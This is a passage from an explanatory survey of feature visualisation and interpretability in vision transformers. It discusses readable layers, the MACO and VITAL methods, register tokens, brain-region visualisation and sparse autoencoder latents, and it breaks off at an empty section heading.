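This noise led Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel to regard the method as close to a random search. That seems too harsh, since every step still follows a gradient, but the images do depend on the noise. Later methods constrain the image in other ways. For example, *VITAL* (2025) matches the image's activations to those of real photographs.

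### Readable and unreadable layers

With all of this in place, keys, queries and values still produced noisy images, while activations inside the feed-forward layer produced recognisable ones. The noisy images from layer 1 looked no different from those from layer 11 (Ghiasi and colleagues use "layer" to mean a whole block), although a network should represent very different things at those depths.

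The published examples may somewhat exaggerate the contrast. The unreadable images show features 0, 1 and 2 of each layer, which looks like an unselected sample. The readable images in the main text show features with scattered numbers, such as feature 32 of layer 5 and feature 58 of layer 6, which were probably picked from a larger set. Selection is unlikely to explain the whole difference, given the long galleries of feed-forward images from many of the models, but Ghiasi and colleagues did not count how many features in each part of the network were readable.

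A small example shows how crowding, the explanation that Ghiasi and colleagues give, could produce this difference. Suppose that a vector has only two entries and the network stores four features in it:

| Feature | Stored as |
|---|---|
| Fur | (1, 1) |
| Feathers | (1, −1) |
| Scales | (−1, 1) |
| Wheels | (−1, −1) |

The first entry rises with both fur and feathers, so an image optimised for it mixes the two. A wider layer can have four neurons, each responding to one combination of entries. The neuron with weights (1, 1) receives 2 from fur, 0 from feathers and scales, and −2 from wheels. The non-linearity reduces the −2 to almost zero, so an image optimised for this neuron shows fur.

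Ghiasi and colleagues offer crowding as a hypothesis and did not test it directly, for example by comparing networks with wide and narrow feed-forward layers. In the example, extra width makes as much room for a neuron with weights (1, 0), which would respond to fur and feathers alike, as for one with weights (1, 1). Something besides width has to favour the (1, 1) neuron, and the obvious candidate is the non-linearity, which keys and queries lack.

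The researchers' failed examples give the hypothesis mixed support. Besides keys, queries and values, they visualised the vectors that enter each attention layer, which also have 768 entries. The images were roughly readable in early layers but not in deeper ones. The researchers think this is because early layers have few features to store and deeper layers have many. This fits the hypothesis, but there is a simpler reason for the earliest images to be readable. Each entry of the vector that enters the first block is a weighted sum of the pixels in one patch, plus a constant, so the image that maximises it is a picture of its weights, however many features the network stores. Also, if early layers store few features, the keys of layer 1 should have been readable too.

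Other evidence is also mixed. *Transformer and Mixer Features*, an informal web page, shows patterned images for single entries at the output of the feed-forward layer in ViT-B/32, where the vector has 768 entries again. This is weak evidence against the hypothesis because the page has no measurements. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) also treats these 768 entries as the transformer's equivalent of channels. In favour of the hypothesis, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports that, in every layer, people found features from the larger dictionaries of sparse autoencoders easier to interpret than raw neurons.

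### From edges to shopping carts

The readable images show the same progression as those from InceptionV1. In ViT-B/32, features in early layers respond to edges and textures, and those in deeper layers respond to parts of objects and then to whole objects.

Ghiasi and colleagues show each feature's optimised image with the ImageNet photographs that activate the feature most and a map of the patches where it is active. For one feature in layer 5, the optimised image looks like gravel. Its top photograph shows a lizard on a pebbly road, and the map is bright on the road and dark on the lizard. The optimised image and the map indicate that the feature responds to the road, although the photograph alone would suggest that it responds to lizards. A feature in layer 6 responds to grass together with snow. Its top photograph shows a wolf in such a landscape, and the map is again dark on the animal.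 In the last layer, one feature responds to shopping carts.

The backgrounds in the transformer images looked better than those in images from convolutional networks, so the group tested how much the networks use backgrounds. When they blacked out the bounding box around the labelled object, ViT-B/16 kept 31.6% of its top-5 accuracy (how often the right class is among its five best guesses) and ResNet-50 kept 18.7%. The transformer also did better when only the inside of the box was visible, at 95.6% against 89.7%, but the rectangular box also contains some background, which may have helped it.

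Transformers also lost less accuracy than ResNets when the researchers filtered fine detail out of photographs. The noisy images from keys and queries are a little surprising given this result, but a network can classify photographs without fine detail and still react strongly to a fine pattern optimised to activate it.

Later studies also found that features progress from simple to complex. The residual replacement study found this order after people labelled thousands of autoencoder features. *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition* (2026) examined a network that applies one block 12 times, where an ordinary transformer has 12 different blocks. The optimised images for the same feed-forward neuron changed from simple periodic textures at early steps to more structured patterns at later ones. Because the neuron's weights are identical at every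 step, the change must come from the richer vectors that reach it. This isolates the effect of depth, though the published example covers only three neurons.

Nguyen, Vuong and colleagues seem to disagree in *Vision Transformer Visualization* (2022). They examined the network's first operation, which multiplies each patch by 768 learned filters. They multiplied a filter with a photograph pixel by pixel, without summing, and inspected the result. Filter 714 appeared to bring out elephants and fish, and filter 732 dogs and cats, so they concluded that the first layer already responds to types of object. This is doubtful because the product contains the photograph, so an elephant remains visible whether or not the filter's output depends on elephants. The filter also covers only 16 by 16 pixels at a time.

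### Features for morbidity, music and "from above"

CLIP models are trained to match images with captions, which contain more than the names of objects. In the two CLIP models, Ghiasi and colleagues found features that seem to correspond to the other words in captions. They report that these features are absent from transformers trained only to classify.

One feature, in layer 5, responds to sharp boundaries between adjacent pictures. The photographs that activate it most include a pair of airport views and the stages of taking an iPod apart, so the researchers connect it with phrases such as "before and after" and "step-by-step". Another responds to scenes photographed from above. A third seems to respond to repetition, because the photographs that activate it most show many copies of all sorts of objects. Its optimised image shows a crowd of people, so someone with only that image would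 have called it a crowd detector.

In layer 10, the optimised image for one feature resembles skulls next to tombstones, and its top photographs show bloody weapons, zombies and skeletons. Ghiasi and colleagues describe it as a feature for morbidity. They link another feature to music because its optimised image shows a disco ball and its top photographs show boomboxes, loudspeakers, a record player and a performer.

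These labels are plausible, but some go further than the evidence. "A straight edge between two unlike pictures" describes the layer 5 feature just as well as "before and after", and a network could detect such an edge much more easily at that depth. For the deeper features, the evidence is one optimised image and seven of the ten top photographs. All the photographs come from ImageNet, which has only 1,000 categories and differs from the captioned web images that CLIP learned from. They also show only the strongest activations.

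A more general difficulty is telling an abstract feature from a polysemantic one. A jumbled visualisation of a transformer's keys is explained as several concepts sharing one entry, while a CLIP feature that responds to a record player and a disco ball is explained as a single concept, music. The main difference is that a person can think of a word that covers the second set.

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, studied the same kind of neuron through its effect on the output. They traced each feed-forward neuron's contribution through the later attention layers to CLIP's final image vector. CLIP places images and texts in the same space, so they could describe each contribution as a combination of a few texts. Most neurons needed several texts, which were often unrelated. The texts for neuron 2914 in layer 9 of ViT-B/32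 mention a stretch limousine, a pinstriped suit and the neck folds of a bullmastiff. The group then generated images that combined such accidental associations. These images often made CLIP choose the wrong class, which is good evidence that the network mixes the concepts.

This counts against the idea that 3,072 numbers are enough for features to separate. The feed-forward layer may well be less crowded than the 768-entry vectors around it, but at least in CLIP many of its neurons still have several meanings. The finding also makes the labels "morbidity" and "music" less certain, since nobody has analysed those two features in the same way.

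### Why the activation maps stay local

The maps for gravel and for grass with snow each outline one region of a photograph. In GoogLeNet, a neuron's limited receptive field would partly explain this, but attention in a vision transformer could make a gravel feature active at every patch. Ghiasi and colleagues found that the maps stay local in every layer except the last, where they become nearly uniform. The map for the shopping-cart feature, for example, is bright across the whole photograph.

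They tested this on the top photographs of each feature. They counted a patch as active if its activation was above 0.5. They blacked out all the inactive patches, then a growing share of the active ones, and recorded how many were still active. If a feature is local, hiding 20 of 50 active patches leaves the other 30 unaffected, so 60% remain active, and plotting the share still active against the share hidden gives a straight line. The plot was straight in every layer but the last.

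According to *Transformer and Mixer Features*, a unit at one patch of a vision transformer generally responds to its own part of the image, while in MLP-Mixer such units often cover the whole image by the fourth block. MLP-Mixer exchanges information between patches with feed-forward layers instead of attention. The vision transformer's units probably stay local partly because each block adds to a patch's vector instead of replacing it, so the patch's own content stays available. This can't be the only reason, because MLP-Mixer does the same, and the vision transformer also seems to learn to keep its patches separate.

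This changes in the last block because the CLS vector must combine evidence from the whole image. Every position uses the same query, key and value matrices, so the patches gather this evidence too. Training doesn't penalise this because the classifier doesn't use the patches' outputs from that block.

Two experiments on ViT-B/16 support this account. In the first, the researchers removed the CLS vector from the first 11 blocks, so that the patches could attend only to each other. Before the last block, they inserted a CLS vector computed without any image, so it was the same for every photograph. In the second, they left the network intact and applied the classifier, which was built for the CLS vector, to the final vector of a single patch.

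| Version of ViT-B/16 | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 84.20% | 97.16% |
| CLS vector present only in the last block | 78.61% | 94.18% |
| Classifier reads one patch, average over patches | 75.75% | 90.99% |
| Classifier reads one patch, best patch | 80.16% | 95.65% |

The first change lowers accuracy by only 5.6 points, and some of that loss may come from running the network in a way it was not trained to run. The CLS vector therefore gathers most of the information it needs in a single block. The second experiment shows that nearly any patch, even one in a corner, ends up with enough information to identify the object. The researchers do not report accuracy for patches in earlier blocks, so this experiment does not show when the patches acquire that information. The maps and the masking test provide the evidence that it happens at the end.

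Ghiasi and colleagues compare the last block to the average pooling at the end of many convolutional networks, which also merges all positions into one vector just before the classifier. A map from the last block therefore does not show which part of a photograph activated the feature.

### Patches that stop being local earlier

Later studies found an exception to this pattern in other vision transformers. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, studied DINOv2, a family of models Meta trained on photographs without labels. In the largest of them, about 2% of the patch vectors are roughly ten times as long as the rest. These vectors start to stand out around layer 15 of 40 and occur on patches that look like their neighbours, such as plain background.

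These vectors have lost much of their local content. A simple classifier could recover a patch's position from 41.7% of the ordinary vectors but only 22.8% of the long ones. They have also gained information about the whole image. A classifier could identify the type of aircraft in a photograph 17.1% of the time from one ordinary patch vector and 79.1% of the time from one long vector. On ImageNet the gap was much smaller, 65.8% against 69.0%. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network reuses patches that carry little information to store global information. When they added a few extra vectors, called registers, to the input for this purpose, the long patch vectors disappeared.

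Size alone does not determine whether a model has such vectors. Only the three largest sizes of DINOv2 had them, which at first made them look like a property of large models. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, repeated the work on more models and found them in small ones too, including DeiT3-S and OpenCLIP-B, an open reproduction of CLIP. OpenCLIP-B had at least as many as the much larger OpenCLIP-H. DINOv2-B and the older DINO had none.

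These findings don't overturn the measurements on ViT-B/16, which is a different model, and even in the affected networks about 98% of patches are ordinary. But features in vision transformers don't always stay local until the last block, and a bright spot on an empty patch of sky may mean the network is storing information there.

The discovery also affects the choice of units. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) traced the long vectors in OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 to the feed-forward layer of layer 6, where fewer than ten neurons are strongly active at exactly the patches with long vectors. Moving these neurons' activations to other patches moved the long vectors too, so the researchers could arrange them in the shape of a heart or move them to an extra vector outside the image. Switching the neurons off lowered the network's ImageNet accuracy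 by about 20%.

These neurons belong to the part of the network that Ghiasi and colleagues recommend for visualisation, yet their function seems to be controlling where the network stores information. The optimisation would still produce an image for each neuron, which a viewer could easily mistake for a picture of something the neuron detects.

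## Constraining the image so that large networks give readable pictures

Ghiasi and colleagues got readable images from vision transformers by choosing the right layer and adding a lot of noise. Two later methods, MACO and VITAL, constrain the image itself. MACO allows only images with the same mix of coarse and fine detail as an average photograph. VITAL requires the image to activate the network's layers much as real photographs do. Both give clearer pictures of large networks than the 2017 recipe, but both use information from photographs, so some of what a viewer sees may come from those photographs rather than from the unit.

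### Why the 2017 recipe degrades

The 2017 recipe stores an image as waves and takes much smaller steps on the fine waves than on the broad ones. This slows the growth of fine patterns but does not limit how strong they can become. Fel, Boissin and colleagues argue in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) that fine patterns still appear in very deep networks. They used the recipe to make ten images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes from a vision transformer, then averaged the strength of each wave across the images. The images had far more energy in the fine waves than ImageNet photographs do. Adding more random shifts and rotations did not remove this excess, which the group did not see in older networks such as VGG.

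They attribute the problem to depth, but their measurement does not test that explanation. The noise cannot come from the uneven filter overlap that produces checkerboards in GoogLeNet, because a vision transformer reads the image through filters that are exactly as wide as their stride and so never overlap.

Images from transformers are harder to read than those from convolutional networks, even when they have no obvious noise. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* applied the same Fourier-based procedure to three convolutional networks and ViT-B/16. The transformer's class images were more abstract and diffuse, without clear boundaries, though the researchers judged this only by eye.

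*VITAL* describes two further faults, repeated patterns and irrelevant features. Patterns repeat in many convolutional networks because the class score depends on an average over all positions, so an image full of small dogs can score higher than an image of one large dog. Irrelevant features appear because nothing in the objective removes them. For example, a unit that detects an animal's face may also respond slightly to grass because the two often occurred together in training, so maximising the unit can also produce grass in the image.

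### MACO: fixing the strength of every wave

Each wave in an image has a *magnitude* r, which is its strength, and a *phase* φ, which is where its crests lie. Along one row of pixels, a wave has the form r cos(kt + φ), where k sets how fine it is. The 2017 recipe changes both r and φ, while MACO (short for "magnitude constrained optimization") changes only φ.

Phases alone can produce very different pictures, because they determine where the edges are. The sum

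sin(t) + sin(3t)/3 + sin(5t)/5 + …

is a row of bars with sharp edges, because all the waves rise or fall together at the same points. If each wave keeps its strength but slides sideways by a random amount, the bars dissolve into an irregular ripple. Fel and colleagues took the idea from experiments on human vision, which found that people recognise objects mainly by phase.

The method works as follows:

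1. Average the magnitude of each wave over a large set of photographs, such as ImageNet. This gives r, which stays fixed from then on.
2. Build an image from r and the current phases φ.
3. Add a little random noise to the pixels, cut out a random crop (on average a quarter of the image) and enlarge it.
4. Compute the unit's activation on the crop, and change the phases in the direction that raises it.
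5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, 256 times in all.

In symbols, with F⁻¹ for the inverse Fourier transform and τ for the random noise and crop, the phases to find are

φ* = argmax E_τ [ f(τ(F⁻¹(r e^{iφ}))) ]

where E_τ is the average over the random changes. Fine waves cannot take over such an image, however strongly the unit responds to them. Fixing the magnitudes also fixes the norm of the image, because the squared norm is proportional to the sum of the squared magnitudes. MACO is therefore a stricter version of the size limit that Erhan and colleagues used in 2009. It fixes the total and also how the total divides among the waves.

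This has a drawback. The image must contain a natural amount of every wave even if the unit needs only a small motif, so the rest of the frame has to contain something. MACO hides this filler with a *transparency map*. To update the phases, the algorithm already has to compute how the activation changes with each pixel:

∂f/∂φ = ∂f/∂x · ∂x/∂φ

It stores the first factor at every step and averages it over the run. Pixels with a large average stay opaque and the others fade out. The map takes almost no extra computation. It shows where the gradient was strong during the run, which is not quite the same as what activates the unit in the finished image.

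### How MACO scored

Fel and colleagues proposed three measures for images of whole classes and tested them on 500 classes. *Plausibility* is the distance between an image and photographs of its class, computed from the network's internal activations. *FID*, a standard score for image generators, compares the whole set of images with a set of photographs. *Transferability* is how often other classifiers name the intended class. In each cell of the table, the first number is for MACO and the second is for the 2017 method. Lower is better in the first two columns, and the last column is an average over six classifiers. FlexiViT is a vision transformer that accepts patches of different sizes.

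| Network | Plausibility distance | FID | Transferability |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlexiViT | 1,473 / 1,815 | 231 / 250 | 81% / 40% |
| ViT | 1,097 / 1,817 | 242 / 258 | 64% / 40% |
| ResNetV2 | 1,248 / 1,837 | 313 / 318 | 91% / 38% |

Other networks recognise MACO's images much more often than the older ones, which is good evidence that the images show their classes. FID hardly improves, so as a set MACO's images are still almost as far from photographs as the older ones.

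The magnitude constraint may explain only part of MACO's advantage. Each method used its own random transformations, and when the group removed them all on FlexiViT, MACO's FID was slightly worse than the 2017 method's (325 against 313). The constraint seems to help only in combination with the crops and noise. *VITAL* later compared the two methods with identical transformations. ViT-L-16 recognised 44% of its own MACO images and 25% of those made with the 2017 method, and ViT-L-32 recognised 25% and 17%. On one convolutional network, DenseNet121, the 2017 method did better. With the same transformations, the constraint probably gives transformers a moderate improvement.

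*Sparks of Explainability* left open whether MACO images help people more than the older ones. The detailed analysis of the same 174 participants answers this for the occlusion task, in which people saw MACO images with the transparency map, MACO images without it, images from the 2017 method, or no visualisation. Compared with no visualisation, the odds of a correct choice were about 2.5 times as high with plain MACO images and about twice as high with the transparency map. Someone who would otherwise be right half the time would be right just over 70% and about 67% of the time, respectively. MACO images also helped more than the 2017 images, which did not help significantly. Adding the transparency map made no significant difference. The vision transformer was the hardest of the three networks to predict.

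All the units in this study were class units, such as "peacock" or "broccoli". A participant who recognises a peacock in the picture can name the class and complete the task from general knowledge. The study also had no group that saw photographs, so it does not show whether MACO closes the gap that Borowski and colleagues found.

Fel and colleagues show images for hidden units from several blocks of FlexiViT but give no scores. In *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) give some idea of how well MACO works on hidden units. For each of 1,000 photographs, they found the six entries of the network's final feature vector that contributed most to its prediction, and used MACO to make an image that activates all six. ResNet-50 classified 92% of these images as the class it had predicted for the photograph, but a vision transformer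 did so for only 11%. When they used sparse autoencoder latents instead of raw entries, the transformer's figure rose to 99%, while ResNet-50's fell to 83%. For transformers, the choice of what to visualise may therefore matter even more than the constraint on the image.

### VITAL: matching photographs inside the network

VITAL gives up the goal of maximum activation. It looks for an image whose activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of photographs associated with the unit:

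1. Choose 50 reference images. For a class unit, these are random training photographs of the class. For a hidden unit, they are the 50 patches of training photographs that activate it most, with at most one patch from each photograph.
2. Run the references through the network and record every channel's activations at all positions, in a few chosen layers.
3. Sort each channel's activations from lowest to highest for each reference, and average the sorted lists.
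4. Sort the activations of the image under construction in the same way, and compare the two lists entry by entry.
5. Change the pixels to reduce the squared differences, and repeat from step 4.

Take a channel with four positions. If two references give (0, 5, 0, 1) and (3, 0, 1, 0), the sorted lists are (0, 0, 1, 5) and (0, 0, 1, 3), and their average is (0, 0, 1, 4). If the image under construction gives (4, 2, 3, 5), its two lowest values should both become 0, its 4 should become 1 and its 5 should become 4. The loss is

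(2² + 3² + 3² + 1²) / 4 = 5.75

The algorithm keeps one strong response and weakens the other three, which discourages repetition. Maximising the channel would raise all four. Sorting discards positions, so the strong response can be anywhere in the frame.

For hidden units, the algorithm also weights the activations by relevance. *VITAL* gives the example of a unit that detects ears. The photographs that activate it also activate background channels, so matching raw activations would put background into the image. *Layer-wise relevance propagation* starts from the unit's output and works backwards, dividing the activation among earlier units according to how much each contributed. In the example, one earlier channel is strongly active on the background but has no relevance there. Multiplying each activation by its relevance before matching removes most of the background.

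### Results on transformers and with people

*VITAL* compared class images using two classifiers, the network that produced each image and a CLIP model that had no part in making it. The table gives the percentage of images that each classified correctly. *Plug-In Inversion* is the earlier method for class images by Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues.

| Images | ViT-L-16, own network | ViT-L-16, CLIP | ViT-L-32, own network | ViT-L-32, CLIP |
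|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 method | 25.3 | 1.7 | 17.0 | 10.3 |
| MACO | 44.3 | 3.9 | 24.9 | 17.5 |
| *Plug-In Inversion* | 100 | 15.7 | 100 | 38.5 |
| VITAL | 99.8 | 68.2 | 89.6 | 56.0 |
| Photographs | – | 64.8 | – | 65.8 |

CLIP recognises VITAL's images for ViT-L-16 slightly better than it recognises photographs. The method still fails on some classes of ViT-L-32, including scorpions and water snakes. VITAL's lead over MACO may be smaller than it appears, because Fel and colleagues reported much better recognition of MACO's images on other transformers, with larger images. The transformer scores cover only class units. The hidden units that VITAL visualises are from ResNet-50, and the VITAL paper leaves a relevance method designed for transformers to future work.

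VITAL's user study had 58 participants. In the first two parts, they rated from 1 to 5 how well images matched the name of a class, and then how well images for a hidden unit matched photograph crops that strongly activate it. In both parts, VITAL's images received roughly ten times as many high ratings (4 or 5) as the others. In the third part, participants described one image in their own words, and a language model scored how close the description was to the true class. VITAL's median similarity was more than 0.2 higher than that of any other method.

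The free descriptions are the best evidence, because people had no label to guide them. The ratings in the second part are much weaker evidence, because people rated how much VITAL's images resembled crops that strongly activate the unit, and VITAL builds its images from such crops.

In a further study, 42 people did the task with partly covered photographs, using units of ResNet-50.

| Images | Class units | Hidden units |
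|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 100% | 95.2% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | – |
| MACO | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| 2017 method | 90.5% | 87.3% |

DeepInversion matches the averages and variances stored in a network's batch normalisation layers. The scores for class units are consistent with each person giving one answer per method. If so, VITAL's lead over MACO on those units is three answers out of 42. The results don't include a group that did the task without images. In a pilot for the MACO study, people who saw no images were right 83% of the time on one version of this task, so the images may have contributed little to these high scores.

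*VITAL* also compared how strongly each method's images activated 90 hidden units of ResNet-50, relative to the 50 photographs that activate each unit most. A score of 0.5 would mean that images and photographs do equally well. VITAL scored 0.56, the 2017 method 0.31 and MACO 0.26. It is odd that the last two did worse than photographs, since they maximise activation. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel had tuned their optimised images to activate each unit at least as strongly as any photograph did. The two methods may have had poor settings in *VITAL*, which would also have made their pictures look worse to the participants.

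### Units with several meanings

Reference images can also help separate the different things a polysemantic unit responds to. VITAL sorts 1,000 patches into groups with k-means clustering and makes an image for each group, rather than using one set of references. Channel 485 of a ResNet-50 layer gives separate images of a burrito and a dog's body, and channel 1524 gives a submarine, a lotion bottle and a bulbul (a songbird). MACO produces a single mixed image for each channel.

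This avoids a fault of the 2017 diversity term, which can add things to an image just to make it different from the others. But k-means returns as many groups as the researcher asks for, even if the unit has only one meaning. The published evidence covers four channels and includes no check that each group activates its channel for a separate reason.

### What comes from the photographs

MACO is fairly safe from the danger that the 2017 researchers saw in strong priors, where a generator might add an arm to every dumbbell. Fel and colleagues avoided generator networks for this reason. Shapes depend on phases, and averaging the magnitudes over many photographs leaves no shapes, so the constraint cannot add an arm. It can still hide what a unit responds to. If a unit responds to fine pixel noise, MACO gives it a picture with a natural amount of fine detail, and the viewer never learns about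 the noise. The group acknowledges this conflict between realism and discovery, which *Feature Accentuation* also describes, and their tests on FlexiViT show it. Without the crops and noise, the class score rose from about 5 to 11.7, but the images became less like photographs. Some oddities survive the constraint. Images from one transformer contained phantom objects, which the group takes to mean that the network ignores hue, probably because its training altered the colours of photographs at random.

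VITAL has a much stronger prior. In its standard form for class units, it takes its target from photographs of the class, and its loss doesn't include the unit or its weights. If all 50 dumbbell photographs include an arm, the target includes the activations that arms produce, even if those activations don't affect the class unit.

*VITAL* answers that it uses no generator, so the target consists entirely of the studied network's own activations, and that relevance scores remove what the unit does not use. It also tests the effect of adding photographs from other classes to the references. With 20 such photographs, CLIP's accuracy on the ResNet-50 images fell from 66.6% to 47.3%. This is still far above the older methods, and *VITAL* describes the result as stable. But only the photographs changed, not the unit, so the 19-point drop shows that the photographs determine much of the picture.

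Relevance scores work better, but they make the images harder to recognise. For the class "agaric", a kind of mushroom, adding them left only the cap and its colour, which suggests that the network does not use the stem. The researchers describe this as a trade-off between what people can easily interpret and what the network uses. The class images in their main benchmark do not use relevance scores, so the high recognition rates come from the less faithful version.

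To separate the two sources, someone could train a classifier on photographs in which dumbbells always appear with both an arm and a coloured label, arranging the training so that the class unit depends only on the label. A faithful visualisation would show the label but not the arm. An easier test would keep the references fixed, change the unit's weights and check whether the visualisation changes. VITAL's standard class images would fail this test by design. The path test of Geirhos and colleagues would not help, because VITAL directly optimises for similar activations. Neither group's evaluation includes such an experiment.

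### Images for predicted brain regions

Feature visualisation can target brain regions whose preferences are already roughly known. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) optimised images for TRIBE v2, a model that predicts brain scans. The image is first processed by V-JEPA 2, a 40-layer vision transformer trained on video. TRIBE v2 then uses the output of two of its layers to predict activity at about 20,000 points on the surface of the brain. Earlier studies often used generator networks, so a face in the result might have come from the generator. Bladon and Bent used neither a generator nor photographs to shape the images.

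They limited the image in other ways. It is grey, and it contains only waves about 8 pixels long or longer in a frame 256 pixels wide. For a target region, they minimised

L = −(mean activity in the region) + (mean activity elsewhere) + λ‖S‖²

where S holds the strengths of the waves and λ is 0.001. Without the second term, the images tended to activate many regions at once. They ran 3,000 steps from each of five random starts, with the same settings for all seven regions.

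The images for the early visual areas grew coarser and more organised from V1 to V4, the order in which the brain processes what a person sees. V1 gave dense fields of small edges, and V4 gave curves two to three times larger. The differences between neighbouring areas were less clear. The image for V3 activated V4 more than V3, and the image for V2 activated V1 more than V2.

All five images for the fusiform face area, which responds to faces more than to other objects, contained facial features. The images for MT, a region that responds to motion, showed radial or diagonal streaks like those in a long-exposure photograph, although the researchers optimised only still pictures. The images for a region that responds to places showed parallel lines, which the researchers declined to interpret as scenes or buildings.

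The best face image had a predicted activity of 0.339 in the face area, against 0.080 for a photograph of a face, 0.039 for a line drawing and −0.020 for random noise. Its predicted activity is about four times the photograph's, but the comparison uses only one photograph, and nobody has shown the image to a person in a scanner. Bladon and Bent interpret the excess as a sign that the optimiser found patterns beyond anything in natural images. A colour version had almost the same predicted activity (0.343), but fine tinted texture covered the face.

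This is reasonable evidence that the face came from the two networks and not from a prior. It is weaker as a test of readability, because the researchers knew which region each image belonged to. The image with the highest activity was not always the most face-like, and in their published grid they replaced one of the five face images with the clearest face they had produced. A fairer test would have people match the images to regions without seeing the labels.

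## Sparse autoencoders and curve detectors in vision transformers

MACO and VITAL make better images of whatever unit a researcher chooses. Researchers can also choose better units, such as the latents of a sparse autoencoder. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto got far more recognisable images from a vision transformer by visualising these latents than by visualising single activation entries. Other work used such latents to survey whole transformers and found curve detectors among the latents.

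### How a sparse autoencoder works

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. Here the input is the vector x that a transformer holds for one patch, with 768 entries in ViT-B/16. The *encoder* multiplies x by a matrix to get a much longer list of numbers, one for each latent. A sparsity rule then sets almost all of them to zero, and the *decoder* rebuilds x from the few that remain. One common rule, TopK, keeps only the k largest numbers:

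z = TopK(W_enc (x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

The vector b is the same for every input. Each column of W_dec is the pattern of 768 entries that one latent adds to the reconstruction, and the columns together form the dictionary. Training adjusts the two matrices and b to minimise the reconstruction loss ‖x − x̂‖² over the activations from many photographs, while the transformer stays fixed. Nobody specifies the features in advance. Because the autoencoder can use only k latents at a time, it reconstructs the activations best when its dictionary contains the patterns that the transformer combines.

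The two-entry vector from the earlier example stores fur as (1, 1), feathers as (1, −1), scales as (−1, 1) and wheels as (−1, −1). Suppose the autoencoder has learned these four patterns as its dictionary. Its encoder weights are half of each pattern, b is zero and k is 1. For a patch with activations (2.2, 1.8), it computes the following.

| Latent | Encoder output | After TopK |
|---|---|---|
| Fur | (2.2 + 1.8) / 2 = 2.0 | 2.0 |
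| Feathers | (2.2 − 1.8) / 2 = 0.2 | 0 |
| Scales | (−2.2 + 1.8) / 2 = −0.2 | 0 |
| Wheels | (−2.2 − 1.8) / 2 = −2.0 | 0 |

The decoder returns 2.0 × (1, 1) = (2, 2). The loss is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08, about 1% of the squared length of x. The first entry alone, 2.2, could have come from fur or feathers, but the latents indicate fur. A patch with both fur and feathers has activations (2, 0), so both latents get 1. With k = 1, the autoencoder has to drop one of them, and the loss is half of the squared length.

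A sparse autoencoder helps with choosing what to visualise by supplying a list of directions to try. Before TopK is applied, a latent's value is the dot product of the layer's activations and a row of W_enc, plus a constant, so each latent corresponds to a direction in the layer, and the usual gradient steps can maximise it. But TopK sets most latents to zero on most images, and the gradient is then zero too, as it is for an inactive unit in GoogLeNet. The search therefore has to start from an image that already activates the latent or use the value before TopK.

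### Labelling 6,600 latents

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* trains TopK autoencoders on the residual stream of three transformers of the same size: a ViT-B/16 that learned from labels, a CLIP model that learned from captions, and a DINOv2 model that learned from photographs alone. For each layer, it uses a dictionary size and a value of k that leave less than 15% of the activations' squared length unexplained. It then sorts 200 hand-labelled latents per layer, about 6,600 in total, into categories such as line, colour, texture, object and position. Two further categories cover latents that mix several things and latents with no visible pattern.

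In a blind comparison, the researchers rated 640 randomly chosen latents and raw neurons per layer as interpretable, maybe interpretable or not interpretable. Sixteen students with no background in the subject did the same task. Both groups rated latents higher in every layer. This is good evidence that latents look more coherent, though a person can see a pattern in a set of photographs and still predict new activations badly. The raw neurons also appear to be entries of the residual stream, which were not expected to be readable. A harder test would compare latents with the 3,072 feed-forward neurons, which gave Ghiasi and colleagues their clearest images.

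Latents in early layers mostly respond to colours, lines and other patterns inside a single patch. Latent 5 of the first layer detects an L-shaped corner, but only when the whole corner falls inside one patch. One latent in the sixth layer responds to the foreheads of many animals, and latents for whole objects are common near the end of the network. The middle layers were the hardest to interpret, with latents for things like the gap between two objects or a vanishing point. Deeper layers generally needed more latents, or a larger k, to reach the same reconstruction error, which suggests that they hold more complex information.

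*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports a similar trend in a 40-layer DINOv2 model, where later layers have more latents that cover a broad category, such as one that responds to both orcas and grey whales. But the layer that holds a feature can change during training. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (2026), Järve, Khajuria and colleagues compared latents across layers and training checkpoints and found that features moved mostly early in training, more often towards earlier layers than deeper ones.

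### Curve detectors and position detectors

The best-known test of InceptionV1's curve detectors used artificial curves, and the residual replacement researchers repeated it on ViT-B/16. They made images with a curve in each patch and varied the angle and curvature. For each curve latent, they plotted the highest activation over all patches and all images with the same angle against that angle. Each curve latent in the second layer responded to its own range of angles, and together the latents covered the full circle.

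This is direct evidence that curves activate these latents and that the latents differ mainly in angle, but there is less evidence here than for InceptionV1. Taking the highest activation hides how a latent responds to different curvatures, since a latent that responds only to tight curves could give the same plot as one that responds to all curves. The test also doesn't show how much of a latent's activity on photographs comes from curves, a share that was modest even in InceptionV1.

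To find *position detectors*, latents that respond to a place in the frame whatever the picture shows, the researchers used a formula. Let r_p be the share of images in which a latent is active at patch p, r its share over all patches, and T the number of patches. The latent's score is

I = (1/T) Σ_p [ r_p log(r_p / r) + (1 − r_p) log((1 − r_p) / (1 − r)) ]

A latent that is equally active everywhere scores 0. With four patches, a latent that is active at the first patch in 80% of images and never at the others has r = 0.2 and scores about 0.38. The researchers counted any latent scoring above 0.05 as a position detector and report a clear gap between these latents and the rest.

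Position detectors respond to particular rows, columns or single patches in early layers, and to broader areas in deeper layers. Their summed activations cover the whole grid. This is less surprising than the result for curves, because the transformer adds a position embedding to every patch at the start, and each position's embedding is the same for every photograph. An autoencoder that reconstructs the early activations will almost certainly need latents for position.

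### The replacement model

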